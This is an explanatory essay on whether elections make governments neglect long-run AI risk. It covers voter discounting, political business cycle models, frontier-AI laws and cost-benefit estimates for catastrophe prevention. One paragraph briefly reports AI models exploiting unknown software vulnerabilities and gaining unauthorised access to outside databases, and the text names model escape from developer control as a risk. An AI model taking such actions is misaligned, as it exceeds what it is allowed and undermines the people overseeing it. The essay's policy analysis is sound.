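# Electoral short-termism and the government of long-run AI risk

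## What electoral short-termism is, and what governments decide about AI

Electoral short-termism is the tendency of elected officials to favour policies whose benefits voters notice before the next election. Political scientists mostly discuss it in connection with pensions, public debt and climate policy, where governments must impose costs now for gains decades later. The discussion has recently extended to artificial intelligence (AI). Some researchers think that AI systems could escape human control, entrench a government that nobody can remove, or help someone kill very large numbers of people. Legislators in Europe and the United States have begun to decide how developers must test and restrain their systems, and they may decide badly if elections lead them to favour the near term.

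The charge of short-termism is hard to assess because people use the term for at least four different things. Voters and politicians may be impatient. They may doubt that a promised benefit will ever arrive. They may not notice when a policy prevents harm. And the people with the most at stake may be unable to vote because they have not been born yet. All four problems apply to flood defences, for example, but each can occur without the others, and a remedy for one may not fix the rest.

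### Four ways to neglect a flood wall

The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defences in England, says that by its own estimate they prevent about £8 of economic damage for every £1 spent (*Better flood protection target exceeded*, 2026). If that is right, the £1 taxpayers pay this year prevents £8 of damage later, in winters when the river runs high.

An impatient voter values the £8 less simply because it comes later. In the standard economic model, the voter discounts the money at a fixed rate for each year of delay. *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008) traces this model to a 1937 proposal by Paul Samuelson. Policy discounting means valuing a policy's benefit less because it arrives later, and impatience is only one possible cause.

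Doubt that a policy will last can produce the same behaviour as impatience. Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole £8 arrives in forty years. A voter who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values it today at £1.14, barely more than the wall costs. Another voter has no impatience but thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that some later government abandons the wall or lets it crumble. She puts the chance that the wall still stands after forty years at about 13 per cent, so she values the £8 at £1.03. In general, a benefit $B$ that arrives in $t$ years is worth $B(1-q)^t/(1+r)^t$ today, where $r$ is the yearly rate of impatience and $q$ the yearly chance that the scheme lapses. Both voters would hesitate over the wall, and a pollster who asked only whether they supported it would see no difference between them.

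Jacobs and Matthews ran a survey experiment to tell the two apart. They showed Americans a reform of Social Security, the federal pension programme, that would immediately raise taxes and trim benefits slightly to head off a funding crisis. Some respondents read that the crisis was five years away, others that it was forty. Jacobs and Matthews (2013) report in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* that support was nearly 20 per cent higher in the five-year version, and that timing mattered only to people who had little trust in government. In the journal version of the study, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) found little evidence that impatience was a significant cause of the difference. This is one experiment about one pension programme, but it is a good reason not to read every vote against a long-term policy as indifference to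 the future.

Doubt of this kind can be sensible. In 2020 the British government promised better flood protection for 336,000 properties by 2027. By 2023 the Environment Agency had cut its forecast to 200,000, according to *Resilience to flooding*, a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending. Inflation explained between half and two-thirds of the cut. The agency was also £34 million short of what it needed for upkeep in 2022–23, which left 203,000 properties at increased risk. The auditors set this number beside the 200,000 but warned that the two are not directly comparable. They added that the government had a vision for flood resilience reaching to 2100 but no concrete plans beyond 2026. They criticised short funding periods and targets but did not blame elections. The agency has since beaten a later target, better protecting 61,898 properties over two years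 against a goal of 52,000. Still, a taxpayer who read the auditors' report could oppose the next flood scheme without being impatient.

Averted harm is hard to see. In the exceptionally wet start to 2026, a few hundred English properties flooded and the Environment Agency protected more than 24,000, many of whose owners may not know what they escaped. Consistent with this, Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters reward the president's party for relief spending, which compensates for harm after a disaster, but not for preparedness spending, which reduces the harm beforehand. They estimate that a dollar of preparedness saves about 15 dollars of later damage. In Germany, Bechtel and Hainmueller estimated that the governing party gained 7 percentage points in the affected areas from its response to the 2002 Elbe flood. Inattention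 may not fully explain this pattern, since voters could also doubt that the preparedness did any good.

Even if voters were patient, trusting and attentive, most of the people who will be alive in 2100 would still have no vote today. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, uses the word presentism for the resulting bias in democratic decisions towards people alive and voting now, over people who will live later. He counts today's children among the losers. Thompson separates presentism from short-sightedness about one's own future, which he considers a failure of prudence more than of morality. A politician can persuade a 30-year-old to pay for pensions by pointing out that she will be old one day. That appeal doesn't work for policies that benefit people in 2100, because those who pay and those who benefit are different people. Democracies usually give people a voice by giving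 them the vote, but they cannot do this for people who do not exist yet. The philosopher Simon Caney, in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, accuses governments of both presentism and short-sightedness.

### What custody of AI behaviour involves

Custody of AI behaviour means deciding what AI systems may do and making sure developers comply. Much of the new law concerns frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. California defines these as models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computational operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier-AI laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Whoever has custody makes five kinds of decision.

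1. What models may do. A rule might bar a developer from releasing a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon, or that attacks computer networks without a human directing it. A government does not have to write such rules line by line. California leaves companies to design their own safeguards and gives public bodies the job of verifying them, as Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains with a group of co-writers led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment.
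2. Which tests a model must pass before release, who runs them and how much the testers get to see. In the European Union, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can request access that includes source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92* of the AI Act.
3. The thresholds at which work must stop. A threshold is a commitment in advance: if a test shows that a model can do some specified dangerous thing, the developer stops training it or withholds it until the problem is fixed. Whoever sets the threshold is deciding how much danger the public should accept in exchange for the benefits, and engineers have no special authority on that.
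4. Audits, in which outsiders check whether a company did what it promised. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, according to Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's overview of American rules.
5. When to halt deployment, and who may order it. The Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. In Congress such powers exist only in proposals, as Tam reports.

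Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated a draft federal bill that would let the government block a model only if it poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than one billion dollars in damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control, and only the Department of Commerce could act, by asking a federal judge to block the model. Because the risk must be near-term, the power would not seem to cover a danger that built up over twenty years.

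To a politician, all five decisions look rather like the flood wall. A compulsory test delays a product that people want, and the company complains at once. If the test works, the benefit is that an attack doesn't happen. The doubt about broken promises also applies, because the next government can loosen a threshold that this one set.

### Catastrophe and lock-in

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, through misuse or through the system's own behavior. The usual example of misuse is a pathogen. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, worry that AI could speed up biotechnology enough for people with relatively little expertise to engineer dangerous pathogens. They give a pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people as an example of a global catastrophe.

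Lawmakers use a far lower threshold. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a risk as catastrophic if a frontier model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars in damage. Two people arguing about "catastrophic AI risk" can therefore have in mind death tolls that differ by a factor of millions. This difference matters for the argument about elections because a disaster at the Californian threshold could happen within one term of office, and voters would notice it.

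Lock-in occurs when values or power arrangements become fixed, for example through AI systems, so that later people cannot easily change them. Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of a totalitarian regime that AI makes robust enough to last for an extremely long time. Dictators have so far needed soldiers, police and informers, any of whom may change sides. A regime that used AI for surveillance and enforcement would need fewer of them. It could establish itself without mass death, and living standards might even rise under it for a while.

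Thompson argues that present citizens cannot know whether people a century from now will want national parks, but can safely assume that those people will need some way of deciding together what they want. So the present generation should above all protect later generations' ability to make such decisions together. By this standard, lock-in would be a grave wrong even if it left later people rich and safe.

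Forecasts of when AI might match people across most kinds of work range from a few years to several decades. In 2023, part of the disagreement was over whether to discuss the distant risks at all. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected the objections of critics who called extinction from AI speculative and a distraction from existing harms such as bias and the loss of privacy. They suggested managing both kinds of risk in proportion to likelihood and impact, as a chemical company does with a possible spill and a threat to its whole business model. Ziosi et al. have since reported that models found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. But Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or a billion dollars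 in damage.

Presentism would still be a problem even if advanced AI arrived as soon as short forecasts predict, because a decision can have effects long after it is made. A government might decide within a single term which AI systems its police and army rely on, and people could live with the consequences for centuries.

Officials can also have legitimate reasons to wait. Ziosi and her co-writers describe an evidence dilemma: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while late ones may leave society exposed. Clarke and Whittlestone describe an older version, the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to steer, and hard to change once they are clear. Delay alone therefore does not prove electoral short-termism, because an official waiting for evidence looks the same for quite some time as one waiting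 for the next election.

### Poor custodians compared with whom?

Every possible overseer of AI behaviour has defects, so elected governments should be judged against the alternatives. The obvious alternative is the companies, which already design the safeguards under California's approach. They know the technology best, but they also face pressure from investors and competitors, and it is far from clear that they take a longer view than governments facing elections.

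Though he criticizes democracies, Thompson grants that they are less inclined than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation to a distant goal. He also counts it a virtue that they attend to actual citizens and hold actual rulers to account. Putting unelected rulers in charge seems an odd way to guard against one of the outcomes people fear from AI, a government that nobody can remove.

On one view, elections make governments neglect distant risks largely regardless of who wins, and AI is a severe case of this. Opponents reply that AI risk is close enough to worry people who vote now. They can cite the American midterm elections of November 2026, when more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The figure covers AI and data centres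 together, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking of catastrophe.

People who accept at least part of the charge disagree about the remedy. Some want an independent agency, so that the next government finds it harder to break the last one's promises. Such an agency is a public body with a legal mandate, and ministers or presidents cannot freely direct or dismiss its leaders. A future-generations commissioner, a public officer who speaks for people not yet born or not yet able to vote, would address their absence from the electorate more directly. Others favor citizens' assemblies, in which citizens chosen by lot study a question, deliberate and make recommendations. Members have more time to think about averted harms than voters do during an election campaign.

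## The case that elections make governments neglect distant risks

In Thompson's account, a democracy can neglect later generations even when its representatives do what democratic theory asks of them. An old argument for voting holds that the people a law affects are its best judges. John Stuart Mill wrote that each person "is the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests". A representative who follows Mill gives great weight to how constituents expect a law to affect them, which leaves less room for considering people who will live under the law later.

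Thompson also blames ordinary impatience, which a responsive government turns into law. Democratic rulers hold power for a limited time, so even well-meaning ones want results before they leave, and the press encourages them. Older voters, who are numerous, win benefits such as Social Security that younger people pay for and cannot expect to receive on the same terms. Extending this to AI takes some inference. A voter of 75 might gain a lot from AI that speeds up medical research this decade but have little personal stake in who controls such systems in 2070. A child could easily have the opposite interests.

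One reply is that parents care about their children, so future people already have advocates. Thompson answers that this concern weakens for more distant generations, and many policies now have their largest effects a century or more later. Another reply is that later generations will be richer and can look after themselves. Optimists about AI could press this point, since many of them expect AI to make everyone's descendants far richer. Thompson answers that wealth does not make up for irreversible damage, including damage to political institutions, which rest on customs that develop slowly. Once citizens lose confidence in their form of government, he says, it may be impossible to restore.

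None of this depends much on when the next election falls. For that, the case has to draw on economics.

### Voters who judge only the current term

In *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle*, Nordhaus (1989) restates a model he first published in 1975. Politicians in the model want only to win elections, and voters judge them on recent results without looking ahead. The government can reduce unemployment for a while by stimulating the economy, but inflation rises and stays up. In the long run, unemployment returns to what economists call its natural rate, whatever the government does.

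Nordhaus splits each term of office into two halves. Leaving out random shocks, inflation $\pi$ in half-term $t$ is

$$\pi_t = \pi_{t-1} - a(u_t - u^*)$$

where $u_t$ is unemployment, $u^*$ is the natural rate and $a$ measures how strongly unemployment pushes inflation down. At the election, which comes at the end of half-term $t$, the incumbent's chance of winning depends on

$$V_t = \theta - \left[u_t^2 + b\pi_t^2 + \frac{u_{t-1}^2 + b\pi_{t-1}^2}{1+\mu}\right]$$

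In this second formula, $u$ and $\pi$ stand for distances from the levels voters would like best, $b$ for how much voters mind inflation, and $\theta$ for any general bias towards or against incumbents. The parameter $\mu$ measures forgetting, so the larger it is, the less the first half of the term of office counts. The formula gives no weight to anything that happened before the last election or will happen after this one.

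Nordhaus solves the model with $\mu$ set to zero, so that voters remember the whole term perfectly, and a cycle still appears. The incumbent does best by choosing $u_{t-1} = ab(\pi_t + \pi_{t-1})$ in the first half of the term and $u_t = ab\pi_t$ in the election half, which means more unemployment early on. Early unemployment lowers inflation in both of the halves that voters will judge, whereas unemployment in the election half lowers it in only one half before polling day, and the later benefit wins no votes.

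For voters who strongly dislike inflation, Nordhaus uses $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.4$, a natural unemployment rate of 6 per cent and an ideal unemployment rate of 4 per cent. If those voters' ideal inflation rate is zero, the equations settle at about 6.6 per cent unemployment in the first half of each term and 5.4 per cent in the second, with inflation permanently around 4 per cent. Average unemployment is 6 per cent, the same as it would have been without any inflation, so the country gains nothing from the inflation.

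Nordhaus says his analysis applies to every decision that trades the present against the future. His examples include delays in treating toxic and nuclear waste and in controlling sulphur emissions. A compulsory safety test for AI models seems to fit too, because a few identifiable firms would pay for it before the election, while much of the harm it prevents would have come afterwards. If a model of inflation can be extrapolated to AI, we would expect governments to impose costly AI rules soon after an election and avoid them as the next one approaches.

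Even principled politicians would have some reason to time benefits for elections. Nordhaus imagines a party that seeks office only to carry out its programme and does not discount the future. This party values a pound of consumption equally at any date, so it loses almost nothing by its own standards if it moves a little consumption from the start of the term to just before the next election. Voters remember the later pound better, so the move improves the party's chances of winning. The proof covers only small shifts within a single term, though, and a party that cared about the future could still refuse to risk a catastrophe.

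Researchers have struggled to find the cycle itself. *Historical Political Business Cycles in the United States* reports little evidence that American output or prices departed from their expected levels in presidential election years, or the years after them, between 1869 and 1929. Davidson, Fratianni and von Hagen found no consistent cycle between 1905 and 1984 either, although economic trends changed before elections when recent results had been bad for the incumbent. Nordhaus himself expected any regular pattern to fade as voters learned about the manipulation.

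### Voters who are hard to fool

Critics of the 1975 model asked why voters would be fooled by the same tactic every four years. If voters knew everything the government knows and looked ahead, an incumbent would gain nothing by stimulating the economy before an election. In *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles*, Rogoff (1987) showed that the problem persists even when voters are rational, if the leader knows something they don't.

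In Rogoff's model a leader uses taxes $\tau$ and her own competence $\varepsilon$ to produce two things, visible public services $g$ and investment $k$ that pays off in the next period:

$$g_t + k_{t+1} = \tau_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Voters see taxes and services straight away, but they don't see the investment or learn for certain how competent the leader was until after they have voted.

Suppose two leaders each raise 100 in taxes. The competent one can turn it into 120 worth of services and investment, and the incompetent one only 100. If both provide services worth 95, the competent leader has 25 left to invest and the other has 5. Both have to live in the country afterwards, and cutting investment hurts more when there is little of it. The competent leader can therefore prove herself by offering more services or lower taxes than an incompetent one would want to match. Voters correctly conclude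 that she is competent, but she has invested less than she would have without an election coming.

This supports a milder charge than the one against Nordhaus's politicians. In the equilibrium that Rogoff singles out, only competent leaders distort their budgets, and only before elections. He thinks the distortion may even do more good than harm, because it shows voters who governs well. He also thinks that attempts to suppress it could push politicians into more wasteful displays of competence. Investments in his model pay off one period later, so it has little bearing on a danger forty years away.

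In *Elections and Macroeconomic Policy Cycles*, Rogoff and Sibert (1988) cite national defence as an area where a government may know more than voters about its recent performance. AI safety is probably similar. A minister may know that the government's testers are too few or too inexperienced to examine a new model properly, while voters mostly notice cheaper services and new jobs. Rogoff adds that the electoral policy cycle would disappear if somebody could monitor the government and credibly tell voters what they found.

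Bonfiglioli and Gancia's work complicates the application of this argument to AI. They also find that incumbents spend too little on costly policies with future returns, in order to look competent, but that uncertainty reduces this bias. Presumably voters learn less about a politician's ability from a good year when luck has a large effect on results, so incumbents have less reason to engineer one. AI policy is among the most uncertain areas of policy. If the result carries over, elections may distort it less than they distort areas such as road maintenance.

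### Four years against forty

Even without manipulation or signalling, a government may not be in office long enough to benefit from prevention. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens at least once in $n$ years is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 3.9 per cent over a four-year term and 33 per cent over forty years.

If the government halves the yearly chance by imposing safety rules on a few companies, the risk during its own term falls from 3.9 to 2.0 per cent, and the risk over forty years falls from 33 to 18 per cent. The government faces all of the companies' anger but is in office for only about an eighth of the benefit.

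If a hundred governments in this position adopted the rules, all of them would suffer politically for it. About 96 would have had no disaster during their term even without the rules. About two would avert a disaster but could not tell that they had. The remaining two would have a disaster despite the rules, and their opponents could say that the rules were useless.

The arithmetic is certain, but the political conclusion also requires that voters reward results and not foresight. Voters who understood the odds could reward the government on the day it adopted the rules. Healy and Malhotra found that Americans reward disaster relief but not preparedness, which suggests that voters often don't reward foresight.

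The argument also depends heavily on the figure of 1 per cent a year. If the risk were 10 per cent a year, the chance of disaster within a single term would be 34 per cent, slightly higher than the chance over four decades at 1 per cent, and a government that ignored the danger would be risking its own survival. The yearly chance of an AI disaster is also unlikely to stay constant while the systems keep changing. The argument from short terms is strong if the danger in each term is small or most of it comes late, and weak otherwise.

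Officials who want to warn about such a danger face similar odds. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, which found that people hesitate to warn about unlikely, large-scale risks because they expect to be called alarmist and blamed for wasting society's resources if nothing happens. Groups including local policymakers and AI researchers showed this reluctance, and it was stronger when the person giving the warning would be held responsible for being wrong. In the example above, an official who warned of a disaster before the next election would seem to have been wrong about 96 times in 100, even if she had stated the odds correctly.

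### Disasters without precedent

Societies usually get better at preventing harms that keep happening. In the standard example of a "tragedy of the commons", herders who overgraze a shared pasture can see the grass thinning and agree on limits. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophes are different because people cannot learn from experience how to prevent them. He considers this a better argument for acting early than uncertainty is.

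Wiener blames the neglect partly on what he calls the unavailability heuristic. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, and nobody can remember an AI catastrophe. He also blames mass numbing. People's concern does not keep pace with the number of victims, so a hundred million deaths do not feel a million times worse than a hundred. His third cause is underdeterrence. The threat of damages restrains a company only up to what it can pay, and no AI developer could pay for a global catastrophe.

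The public often worries more than experts about risks that people know from experience, but Wiener thinks it worries less than experts about rare catastrophes. His claim is about attitudes, but if it is right, elections would tend to make governments too cautious about familiar dangers and not cautious enough about unfamiliar ones, because politicians follow the public in both cases. Wiener also warns that precautions can create catastrophic risks. For example, banning an AI model that could help design vaccines might leave people more exposed to a pandemic.

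Experts may struggle to close the gap even if they are honest. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo 2022) models people who contribute to a shared harm and an expert who cares only about the general good but cannot prove what she tells them about the damage. If the contributors are numerous or the damage is mild, they ignore her and act on what they already believed. This is probably because she wants everyone to cut back further than they would for their own sake, so they know she has a motive to exaggerate. The result may not hold for the developers of frontier models, who are few and could do severe damage. It seems to apply better to the millions of people who use AI products or invest in the companies.

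Unlike the hazard example, Wiener's diagnosis does not depend on elections, because a dictator's advisers have no memory of an AI catastrophe either. It fits a disaster that would kill everyone the first time it happened better than it fits cyberattacks, since governments can learn from a series of small attacks before a large one comes.

### When the danger itself makes people impatient

In Growiec and Prettner's model (*The Paradox of Doom*, 2025), people who come to believe that extinction is a real possibility become less patient, and so less willing to pay for protection against it. This is a reason to doubt that governments will act once people accept the danger.

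They assume that humanity faces a constant chance $M$ of extinction each year, and that each person faces a constant chance $m$ of dying for other reasons, regardless of age. They leave out every other reason for preferring the present. A selfish person then multiplies the value of anything $t$ years away by $(1-m)^t(1-M)^t$, her chance of living to enjoy it. For somebody who cares equally about her whole family line, in a population of constant size, the factor is $(1-M)^t$, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

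Suppose she raises her estimate of $M$ from 0.1 to 1 per cent a year. A benefit forty years away is then worth 67 per cent of what it would be worth today, down from 96 per cent, because she now sees a 33 per cent chance that humanity won't last that long. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this mechanism helps explain why societies spend too little on preventing climate change, pandemics and catastrophes from AI.

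They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will work, because those people can approve the measure and lower their estimate of the danger at the same time. This is a big exception, since anyone who proposes a measure against extinction claims that it will work. Their formula also implies that, if every year is equally good, humanity can expect $1/M$ good years including the present one, which is a hundred years when $M$ is 1 per cent and ten when it is 10 per cent. Halving the danger adds a hundred years in the first case but only ten in the second. The incentive to reduce the danger therefore shrinks as the danger grows, but ten more years for everyone would still justify delaying many product launches.

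The paradox therefore applies most strongly to investments that pay off only if humanity survives anyway, such as pensions, and to safety measures whose effect people doubt. Growiec and Prettner derive the result mathematically and do not test it on people. Their model contains no parties, terms of office or votes, so a hereditary monarch or an appointed regulator who reasoned this way would be just as impatient. At most, it suggests why voters might not demand protection even after understanding the danger.

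### Decisions that outlast the government

Short terms normally limit the damage a government can do, because a later majority can repeal a bad law. Thompson points out that repeal may come too late, since the effects of many laws are irreversible. An incumbent with two years left could carelessly write short-run preferences into AI systems that stay in use for decades.

Suppose a minister buys a system to decide claims for welfare benefits. She asks the supplier to reduce waiting times and spending, because voters will notice both before the election. Nobody thinks much about appeals or unusual cases. The department dismisses most of its experienced caseworkers, and other agencies begin to rely on the system's decisions. Ten years later a new government wants different priorities, but it no longer employs anyone who could run the service without the system or who fully understands how to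 change it. Poor people's claims are still decided according to what the minister thought would please voters a decade earlier.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes a similar process in a future where AI systems help allocate public resources. Institutions attend to visible crises and neglect slow, hidden risks. Experts in prevention get moved to emergencies or leave, and the institutions lose the ability to question the AI's decisions. The values people built into the systems at the start then stay in force after society's own values have changed. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 with standard safeguards. Those figures come from a single-author workshop paper and depend on equations Sahoo chose, so they are not much use as forecasts. Sahoo blames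 competition for attention and growing reliance on AI and does not argue from short terms of office, so the link between elections and this lock-in of values is an inference.

Electoral short-termism could plausibly lead to lock-in through carelessness, since a minister who will soon leave office has less reason to pay for keeping a system easy to change. Frequent changes of government also give more people the chance to make an irreversible mistake. If each new government had a 5 per cent chance of making one (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of ten governments would do so is about 40 per cent.

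Short-sightedness does not explain deliberate lock-in, since a leader who wants her party's values to govern the country for a century is thinking far ahead. A ruler who never faces an election also has far more time to entrench those values.

### Where the mechanisms disagree

Some of these mechanisms would operate under any form of government.

| Reason for neglect | Does it depend on elections? | What should reduce it |
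|---|---|---|
| Future people have no vote | No, since other systems give them no vote either | Giving somebody the job of speaking for them |
| Voters judge only the current term | Yes | Voters who look ahead |
| Leaders want to look competent | Yes | Outsiders who can show voters how well the government has prepared |
| The benefit of prevention comes after the term | Mostly, though any official with a short tenure is affected | Longer terms, or a danger close enough to fall within one |
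| Nobody has experienced the disaster | No | A smaller disaster that people survive and learn from |
| Extinction risk makes people impatient | No | Confidence that a particular measure will work |
| A departing government leaves AI systems that are hard to change | Partly | Systems that a successor can alter or switch off |

If Wiener is right, a publicity campaign that makes an AI catastrophe easier to imagine should increase support for preventing it. On Growiec and Prettner's account, the same campaign could make people care less about the future unless it also convinced them that some action would help. An experiment could compare a frightening message with the same message plus a credible plan.

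The electoral calendar offers another test. Nordhaus's model implies that governments will find costly AI rules easier to pass early in a term than late. If governments instead neglect distant risks because the people affected have no vote, that neglect should be about the same every year. So if ministers are as slow to act just after an election as just before one, the date of the next election is probably not the reason.

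## The case that AI risk is close enough to concern present voters

If an AI disaster could kill present voters, a government needs no special concern for posterity to act against it. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that Americans alive today would gain so much from preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that their government should spend far more on prevention, even if future generations did not matter. If that is right, presentism can't fully explain why governments neglect these risks, because present voters are losing out too.

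### Why longtermism asks too much of a democracy

Longtermists are particularly concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well. One of their main arguments for preventing catastrophes is that extinction would stop an enormous number of future people from living happy lives. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot build policy on this argument. Many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed, and those who accept it seem committed to making extreme sacrifices.

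To see why, suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives (an invented figure). Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average. The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation puts on saving a life is $7 million, so the government should be willing to pay $7 trillion for this cut, or about a quarter of a year's national output. The same reasoning would justify spending as much again on another cut of the same size.

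Shulman and Thornley give more concrete examples. A government that took the argument seriously might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. It might build underground colonies where residents would live permanently apart from everyone else and train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call such a programme "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and sustain it.

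Shulman and Thornley recommend cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies have had to apply to major regulations since the Reagan administration. An agency estimates what citizens would pay for a policy's benefits and compares this with the policy's cost. Shulman and Thornley would also count what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges that help humanity recover from a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. In their view, the government should not spend much more than citizens are willing to pay.

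### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risks over the next hundred years they rely on the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the risk of full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Ord reached the AI figure by multiplying a 50 per cent chance that human-level AI arrives within the century by a 20 per cent chance that it then destroys humanity's potential. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

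$$1 - (0.90 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 17\%$$

If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 per cent per decade. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore about 1.03 per cent. Shulman and Thornley lower this to roughly 1 per cent to allow for people who would have died of something else first, and note that it is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

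Their package of precautions includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network to monitor waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. It would cost about $320 billion over ten years, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that it would lower the risk of a catastrophe during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade and discount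 it at 7 per cent a year, the highest rate American regulators recommend. In dollars, this gives

$$\frac{330{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00055 \times 7{,}000{,}000}{1.07^{10}} \approx 646 \text{ billion}$$

About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The package costs $400 billion, so it passes a cost-benefit test even if the government ignores everyone born later. Shulman and Thornley deliberately chose cautious assumptions for this calculation. Their best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a typical value of life and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

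The assumed cut in risk is the weakest part of this argument. Shulman and Thornley don't derive the 0.1 points from the 17 per cent or from the record of any earlier programme. They say it is a low bar and seems plausible, which may well be true, but a sceptical finance ministry would want more justification. Also, only $10 billion at most of the $320 billion goes on AI safety and governance, while about $300 billion goes on biological threats.

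### If the AI estimate is ten times too high

Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI is the most speculative of the three. Suppose the true figure is 1 per cent.

| | AI risk of 10% a century | AI risk of 1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a global catastrophe in a century | 17% | 8.8% |
| Chance in a decade | 1.85% | 0.91% |
| An American's chance of dying in one this decade | About 1% | About 0.5% |
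| Share of the decade's risk that the package must remove to be worth $400 billion | 3.3% | 6.8% |

The total risk falls by only about half, because pandemics and nuclear war remain. The $646 billion benefit stays the same if the package still lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but falls to about $320 billion if the package removes the same proportion of a smaller risk. That is less than the rounded cost and about equal to the itemised one, so the cautious version of the argument no longer clearly works. The package would still be worth about four times its cost on Shulman and Thornley's best guess about its effectiveness.

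The case for the AI spending is stronger than the case for the whole package because the AI spending costs so little. At the same cautious value of life and discount rate, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the decade's risk by 0.0015 percentage points. That is about 0.15 per cent of the AI risk on Ord's estimate, or 1.5 per cent if his estimate is ten times too high. A research programme wouldn't have to be very successful to do that, although one that discovered nothing useful wouldn't be worth funding at any price.

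The economist Charles Jones reaches a result for AI alone that depends more on its assumptions. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from an official value of about $10 million per life. At that value, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death, which is more than annual US output per person of about $85,000. His main calculation gives no weight to future generations. It assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction at the end of the next ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of this risk, with a full year's GDP removing a quarter of it. In his model, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. When he varied the assumptions, it was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of simulations. Jones told his university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that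 he thinks the right amount is far larger than current spending.

The 15.8 per cent figure is hard to accept even on Jones's own assumptions. Over ten years it would cost the average American about $134,000 at today's incomes and lower her chance of death from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The $100,000 figure makes more sense as a ceiling. On that basis, Americans should pay up to 12 per cent of their income each year for a decade to remove the danger completely, and much less to remove only some of it.

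Jones reports that if the risk is 0.1 per cent, optimal spending in his model is zero. The AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package can still be worth funding after the same tenfold cut in risk, because they think some cheap, useful projects remain unfunded. In Jones's model, even the first few billion dollars achieve very little. Neither paper measures how much a given sum would reduce the risk, and the disagreement depends on that at least as much as on the size of the risk.

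### Toby Ord's reply

Ord, himself a longtermist, replied to a draft of Shulman and Thornley's chapter. He welcomed the cost-benefit analysis and sympathized with the idea that concern for people alive today justifies substantial spending. But he thought the benefits exceeded the costs by too little. If a package is only just worth its cost, its least useful parts probably aren't worth theirs, and an official who did the sums properly would remove them.

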